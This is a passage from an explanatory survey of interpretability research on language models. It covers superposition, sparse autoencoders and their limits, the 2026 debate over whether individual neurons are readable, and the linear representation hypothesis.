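This is possible because a space with n dimensions can hold only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space of 7,168 dimensions, the size of Kimi K3's residual stream, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.012 (one divided by the square root of 7,168).

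Superposition also depends on features being sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Overlapping features interfere only when they are active together, which rarely happens if each one is rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats rare features as good candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

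Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on a very small network. Its input x is a list of made-up features, each of which is zero on most inputs and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. When the constants b are negative, relu removes small amounts of interference. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on more important features.

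Suppose there are five features and h has two numbers. The five directions can form a pentagon, 72 degrees apart, so that neighbours overlap by 0.31 and the rest by −0.81. With directions of length one and every constant set to −0.31, the outputs are:

| Features with value 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
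| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the directions for features 1 and 3 add up to a point exactly along the direction for feature 2. The network's output therefore shows feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the two features that are present. Collisions like this would be common if each feature were present half the time, because 81% of inputs would contain two or more features. That share drops to 8% if each feature is present 10% of the time.

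The trained networks behaved as this reasoning predicts. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

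This proves that ordinary training can produce superposition. The researchers could be sure because they had made up the features themselves. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments suggesting superposition in early layers but dedicated neurons for some high-level features in middle layers. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

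Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, so finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that a network uses it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the average loss is about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the loss is about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which noise or a training penalty also led to polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train language models whose neurons would each have one meaning, but gave up and looked for features in finished models instead.

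### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores sparse features as directions, researchers might recover them by looking for a set of directions such that each list of activations is the sum of just a few. They do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on activations from the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a standard version:

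fᵢ = relu(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

x is a list of activations from the model. The SAE compares x with each learned pattern eᵢ to get a strength fᵢ, then adds up the directions dᵢ, weighted by their strengths. b and cᵢ are learned constants. Many researchers call each item in the SAE's list a latent, to distinguish it from any feature of the data it may correspond to. Anthropic's papers call the items features.

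The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, which is small when the sum is close to the original activations. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, so training favors using few of them. A larger λ makes the reconstructions sparser but less accurate. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

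The penalty can lead an SAE to combine properties that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each property reconstructs this exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single "blue square" latent along (0.71, 0.71) also reconstructs it exactly, but with a strength of 1.41 and so a penalty of only 1.41λ. The penalty also makes all strengths slightly lower than the values that would give the best reconstruction.

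Several newer designs address the problem with strengths. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold.

Researchers also train a related tool, the transcoder, to predict an MLP block's output from its input. A transcoder therefore approximates the block's computation, whereas an SAE describes one set of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compares the two and favours transcoders.

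### What Anthropic found in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 latents, of which 168 were never active and 292 were almost never active.

One author scored the interpretability of a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest responses. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not guess what the neuron represented. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote explanations of latents and neurons, then used them to pick out words that each one makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

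One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which the latent was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic, which is good evidence that the model uses it. The researchers found no equivalent neuron. The closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

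The parallel study *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used SAEs on models with more layers. Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2024. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

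Another Claude model rated, from 0 to 3, how well text that activated a latent matched the latent's description. For four hand-picked latents, nearly all the text that produced the strongest activations matched well, while text that produced weaker activations matched less well. In random samples, latents were also easier to interpret than neurons. These scores measure whether the concept is present when the latent is active, but Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether the latent is active every time the concept appears.

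Some latents were surprisingly abstract. One responded to misspelled variables, division by zero and other errors in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers increased its activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set its activation far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the error.

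In the best-known experiment, researchers set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Because that is so far outside the normal range, removing latents that were active at normal values gave better evidence of how the model ordinarily works. For the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the latents that contributed most to the model favouring "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

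### What the dictionaries leave out

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the researchers conjectured that a sufficiently large SAE would find an ideal set of "true features", partly because of feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger SAE. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became 2 in the middle-sized SAE and 11 in the largest. Splitting can uncover real distinctions. A latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three, and the researchers were surprised to find that one responds mainly to base64 that encodes ordinary text. But they had no principled way to decide when to stop splitting.

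In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent already represents the same information. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". If the direction for "lion" already includes the first-letter information, the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by leaving the general latent inactive on "lion". Someone who reads the general latent would then wrongly conclude that "lion" doesn't start with L.

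SAEs also miss part of what is in the activations. The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They estimate that an SAE would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

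In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP block's contribution to lowering the loss, and the largest SAE kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that these percentages may make the method look better than it is, because the remainder probably involves a very large number of rare features.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the hope that SAEs find true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They compared SAEs of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2 Small, by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If this improves the reconstruction, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure",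 while an SAE with 768 had nothing like it. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete. Larger ones still have errors, since an SAE 128 times the size of the smallest reduced the squared error only from 2.72 to 1.14.

They also found that many latents in large SAEs combine several concepts, as expected from the blue square example. They trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents, and it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany and several other parts. When given a list of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

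This is strong evidence that the set of features is incomplete, but somewhat weaker evidence that individual features can be divided. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it has the same kinds of bias as the first. A model might also use the "Einstein" direction as a single unit even if it resembles a sum of other directions.

### Different starting points and random networks

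If SAEs found the true features, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if the patterns that detect them overlapped by at least 0.7 and the directions they add did too. The SAEs shared 42% of their latents on a small Pythia model and 30% on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents still appeared in only one.

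The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another SAE responded to word fragments, often in languages other than English. A single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable latents.

SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, smaller SAEs agreed more than larger ones, and longer training increased agreement. Earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement. The effects of size and design help explain why Bricken and colleagues had been optimistic. They compared two separately trained transformers and found that the activations of a typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they used a small SAE of the older design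 and allowed several latents to have the same match.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) questioned the scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain each latent, then scored the explanation by how well it could be used to predict which words in a text activated that latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers represented each occurrence of a word with a new random list of numbers.

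A high average score, then, doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Even a network with random weights turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find latents for single words, which are easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. This agrees with a 2023 control in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights in a copy of their model. They found many latents for single words but could make little sense of the rest. So the evidence that SAEs reveal learned structure comes more from abstract latents and the effects of removing latents than from average scores.

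### Replies and newer versions

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defence against the problem of random starts. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another SAE, across several models and designs. Stable latents accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

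They also found that different SAEs can describe the same low-dimensional region with different latents. For example, latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can together describe any point in a plane, and so can latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other, so a matching test with a threshold of 0.7 would count all six as different, even though both sets cover the same plane.

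If that is the usual explanation, researchers can trust the regions that SAEs find more than the individual latents. The explanation still wouldn't support the idea of a unique list of features, and good performance doesn't show that the list is stable. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

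Researchers at Anthropic have trained SAEs on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, because an ordinary SAE produces far too many activations to read (*Circuits Updates*, 2026). In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it (the right answer is 88). The ordinary SAE's strongest latents related to arithmetic and digits, while the averaged SAE's strongest latent related to wrong answers to number puzzles.

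The averaged SAE is better for summarizing a turn than for capturing its details. When Claude judged which SAE's latents described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged SAE's 77% of the time. But when Claude used the latents to identify the right turn among ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one, which often has latents for specific phrases.

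Even a perfect dictionary would not solve a problem that Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider central in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. If features overlap, some connections between them exist only because of the overlap and play no useful role. Researchers can often ignore these connections when tracing a single example, but not when describing the whole model.

Some researchers also doubt that SAE features are much easier to interpret than the model's own parts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues this for MLP blocks.

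### What counts as a feature?

Much of this dispute depends on what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be a property that people understand, but that would exclude anything a network might discover about proteins that nobody understands yet. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

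Researchers also use the word for the latents of an SAE, for the units of a canonical set, and for directions that affect a model's output in a way that fits what activates them. The findings look different under each definition:

| A feature is … | What holds up | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Everything, trivially | The interest of "more features than neurons", since there is no limit on the number of functions |
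| A property that people understand | The Arabic and code-error latents, and many that appear in only one SAE | The link to learning, since random networks also have such features |
| A property that a large enough network would give its own neuron | Superposition in the toy model, which assumes such a network | Any firm verdict on SAE latents, since nobody has the larger network |
| A latent in an SAE | The counts of 4,096 and 34 million | The idea that these counts are facts about the model, since researchers choose the SAE's size |
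| A unit in a unique, complete and indivisible set | No set found so far in a language model | The claim that a larger SAE will find one |
| A direction, or group of directions, that the model uses | The results of removing latents, and probably the stable latents | Latents that have only an explanation in their favour |

The last definition fits the evidence best. It lets researchers say that a model uses a direction for Arabic script without saying how many features the model has. It also requires them to test each latent's effects before calling it a feature, and nobody has done that by hand for 12 million latents. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of SAE and picking the one that suits the task. Hu and colleagues go further, proposing that the choice of unit, whether neuron, latent or something larger, be treated as a hypothesis to test along with the rest of the explanation.

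## Can single neurons be read after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that a network's own neurons were too mixed to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, withdrew it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others had misread the classic evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

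Calling a neuron readable could mean that someone has found a label that fits the inputs known to activate it. It could mean that the label also predicts when the neuron will fire (have an activation far from zero) on new text, or that such labels together explain what the model does. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

### The cat, the car and the dogs

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made it famous in *Zoom In* (2020), along with a circuit in which a car detector passed its signal to neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They interpreted the circuit as superposition. They thought the network had too few neurons, so it stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover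 it.

Cammarata now rejects both readings. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes how he re-examined the neuron. The earlier work had relied on feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to maximise the neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur even where they weren't needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata used a version that stays closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and he also looked at what lowers its activation. Fox faces, flames and a fireboat's water jets activated it, while balls and wheels lowered its activation. He concludes that the neuron detects V shapes.

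On the same account, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides. Dogs in many photographs fit that description, and so do the fronts of cars. Superposition would require a later neuron to recover "car" from the combination, and Cammarata says none does. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

The flames and water jets are the best evidence for the new reading of 4e:55, that it responds to V shapes. They have nothing to do with cats or cars, but a V-shape detector should respond to them. However, people can find a V in many pictures. A stricter test would check whether cats and cars stop activating the neuron when the camera angle hides the V.

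### Recursive generalization

If networks don't pack unrelated things together, we need another explanation for why so many neurons look mixed. Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that responds to one thing extends its response during training to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last of these would probably call them unrelated.

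If superposition is why a neuron responds to several things, knowing one of them reveals almost nothing about the others, so researchers have to separate the network's overlapping features before they can study it. If recursive generalization is the reason, the things are related, and a researcher who knows one can look for the others among similar concepts.

One difficulty with the theory is that people can connect almost any two things by a long enough chain. Leiphone illustrates the theory with a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. That chain would prove very little if someone composed it after seeing a neuron respond to both rapeseed and broccoli. Cammarata has better evidence. He retrained InceptionV1, picked the least legible neurons he could find and followed them as they developed, and he reports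 that each spread to related things in reasonable steps. A sequence observed during training is harder to invent than a story about a finished neuron, although he still had to judge which steps were reasonable.

He also tried to induce superposition. According to Leiphone, he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, each of the 10 should have responded to several unrelated features. Instead, the neurons stayed readable but became less specific, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

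This is a weaker test than it looks. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were absent from most inputs. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition among curve detectors. The toy features were also unrelated by construction, while curves at different angles belong to an obvious broader category that a network could represent instead, so both results can be right. Cammarata's other experiment is more relevant because it involves rarer things. He trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and in the smaller ones a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

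### Ninety per cent of what?

From a preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related things, and he can't yet explain the other 2–4%. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The simple neurons described earlier used relu, which never gives a negative number. In many current language models, each neuron calculates two sums from the residual stream, a gate g and a second number u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a smooth relative of relu:

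activation = silu(g) × u, where silu(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

If g is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and about −7.9 when u is −2. If g is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is only about −0.14 when u is 2. A neuron can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts these as two poles. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, so they would still have two jobs each.

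He contrasts his figures with two much lower ones from 2023. He had started a project at OpenAI in which one language model wrote descriptions of another's neurons, and the project found about 1.7% of those neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The difference could come from the models, the tools or the thresholds.

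Changes to image models explain a good deal of why their neurons are now easier to read. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. When Cammarata added now-standard architectural improvements, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also had better tools, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it and examines it with those tools.

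For language models, several things changed at once. The 2023 models were smaller and older, and their neurons' activations rarely went far below zero, so the unit of counting also differs. The tools have improved too. In one of Cammarata's examples, an automated tool had assigned several unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

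The thresholds may matter just as much. Bricken and colleagues' rater saw examples from the whole range of a neuron's activation. Cammarata says his percentage depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single concept. For example, the Titanic neuron responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. One researcher could count that as one concept with offshoots, and another as three concepts. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he included one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

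The rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be taken as a measure of how much cleaner language models have become until someone applies the 2023 rubric to Qwen3-32B, or the 2026 tools to models from 2023.

Even a high score on a fixed rubric would need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with an uncertainty and testing it against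 specific alternatives, which for neurons means checking whether a label predicts anything.

### From labels to predictions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, reported such tests in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses experts in place of single MLP blocks.

They began with the weak activations. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the probability it typically gives the correct token by about 6%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their usual distribution. This partly supports Cammarata's thresholds, because if weak activations contribute little, a label that ignores them loses little.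 But an average rise of 2.9% could hide larger damage on unusual inputs.

Next, they asked how many roles a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This is a better criterion than whether the activating texts look alike to a person, since texts about different subjects may require the same computation. But one neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

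Finally, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, where activations were strong. The researchers removed the neuron and inserted the predicted values. This repaired 73% of the damage that could have been repaired.
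- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is the easiest of these. A passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random passage, but much harder to tell from one about Utah. An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would pick 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and 4,995 in which it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right.

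The other tests are more demanding. To write text that sets a record, the model probably needs more than a vague theme; it needs a description of what drives the neuron's strongest activations. Simulation has the advantage of measuring errors by their effect on the model. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible simulation could undo 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean that the predictions undid about 5.8. That is good evidence that a label can predict strong activations, but it doesn't show what would happen if simulated values replaced thousands of neurons at once, since their errors could add up.

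### What a neuron adds

A neuron's label usually describes what activates it, but a neuron can also be described by what it does once it is active. Each neuron has a fixed list of output weights, w, and adds its activation times w to the residual stream. With an activation of 7.9 it adds 7.9w, and with −7.9 it adds the exact opposite.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output. They were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to popularise sparse autoencoders. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, adds the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic, even though its output is the same in both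 cases. An existing automated description of its inputs doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is separate evidence that arbitrary mixtures are uncommon, though the figure isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 2–4%, which concerns poles that nobody has understood. The finding also suggests why earlier descriptions did badly. If a neuron's inputs share only the word that should come next, a description of the inputs will miss what they have in common, as it did for the Titanic neuron.

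Earlier work had suggested that a model represents a concept differently from one layer to the next, so a label for a neuron's output in layer 10 might be useless in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap also tested this objection by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

Third, they conclude that facts are spread over many neurons but still readable. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

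These neurons are readable only in a limited sense. A label such as "adds John" accurately describes how the model arrives at its last step, but not how it identified the question as being about a Gospel, or why this neuron fired and the one for "Luke" didn't. Those depend on other neurons and on the attention heads, which have no neurons of this kind.

### Do the labels explain the model?

A full explanation would have to include every neuron that matters for an output, and there are a great many. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss from Tigges and colleagues as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token to stay within it. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. In every family of ordinary models, those without experts, the larger models needed a smaller share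 of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
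| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one label per second, a person would need about 79 hours to read the labels for a single token of the largest Gemma model.

The study also qualifies the original 92.2%. Tigges and colleagues did not touch the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are selected on the same terms, the model must keep 12% of them to stay within the budget. In two other models with experts, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sent similar tokens to the same experts. That may not apply to the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

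The study's title goes further than its results. The rising count shows that larger models use more neurons at a time, but it doesn't measure whether any of those neurons is hard to label. Cammarata's theory predicts some increase, since a larger model would have specific neurons where a smaller one has general ones. He also expects AI agents to do much of the reading, so 79 hours of human time is not necessarily an obstacle. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of labels to test the 90% figure. The count does show that labelling neurons leaves most of the explaining undone, since someone still has to work out how 286,000 labelled contributions combine into one prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE latents, which helps when tracing a particular behaviour.

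The choice of text is a further problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that people wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Labels that do well on ordinary text may do worse on the strange inputs that produce such behaviour. The label "Colorado", for example, would be an excellent predictor on most text but would fail on inputs that involve the neuron's rare mode. Researchers could check the label on unusual inputs, but they often don't know which ones to try.

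Several established researchers were unconvinced by the essay when it appeared, before the November studies. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. According to the same summary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports Nanda's complaint that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

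Potts was fair to call the claim a hunch when it was presented as a working hypothesis with preliminary figures. That criticism is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have published quantitative tests. His other point still has force, because labelling a neuron is only the start of explaining a computation, and the hard part comes afterwards. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

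Combinations of neurons probably matter a good deal, even if every neuron has one clear meaning. Kimi K3's experts have far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so many of the neurons' outputs must overlap. A later neuron receives the sum of these outputs, and nobody can tell from the neurons' labels alone how much of its activation comes from the contributions that seem relevant. Researchers who could read every neuron would therefore still need to study directions and the interference between them.

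Nanda's position also reflects a different view of the field's purpose. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Someone who holds that view will want to know what neurons can do that simpler methods can't. Shone and Dunlap began to test this in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

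## What do networks represent internally, and in what form?

Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and neuron labels rely on the assumption that a network stores a concept along a direction in its activation space, with a single neuron as the simplest case. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It holds for many concepts but not all, which limits what tools can find when they translate activations into words.

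### Concepts as directions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. A hypothetical model can illustrate how they differ. It represents each word with two numbers, with man as (2, 1), woman as (2, 3), king as (5, 1) and queen as (5, 3).

- **Pairs.** Words that differ in only one concept differ by the same direction. Woman minus man is (0, 2), and so is queen minus king.
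- **Reading.** A linear probe can measure the concept. Here the second number is enough to tell male from female.
- **Changing.** Adding the direction changes the output for that concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. Adding (0, 2) to king gives queen, who is still royal.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that, with a suitable way of measuring angles, a single direction can capture the difference between paired words such as "king" and "queen", be used to read a concept from the model's activations, and be used to change that concept in the output. It reports finding such directions for most of the 27 concepts tested in Meta's Llama 2 7B. In practice, researchers often establish only one of these uses, because a probe tests only whether a concept can be read, and steering tests only whether it can be changed.

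The hypothesis also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that networks represent many concepts along directions, and the SAE latent for Arabic script is one of many examples that support it. The strong form is that networks represent everything this way, so a single counterexample would refute it.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

One apparent counterexample turned out to support the hypothesis. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data contained only the squares played, in order, from 20 million randomly generated games, without the rules or a picture of the board.

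Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, had an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time. A second version's training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, its error rate was only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

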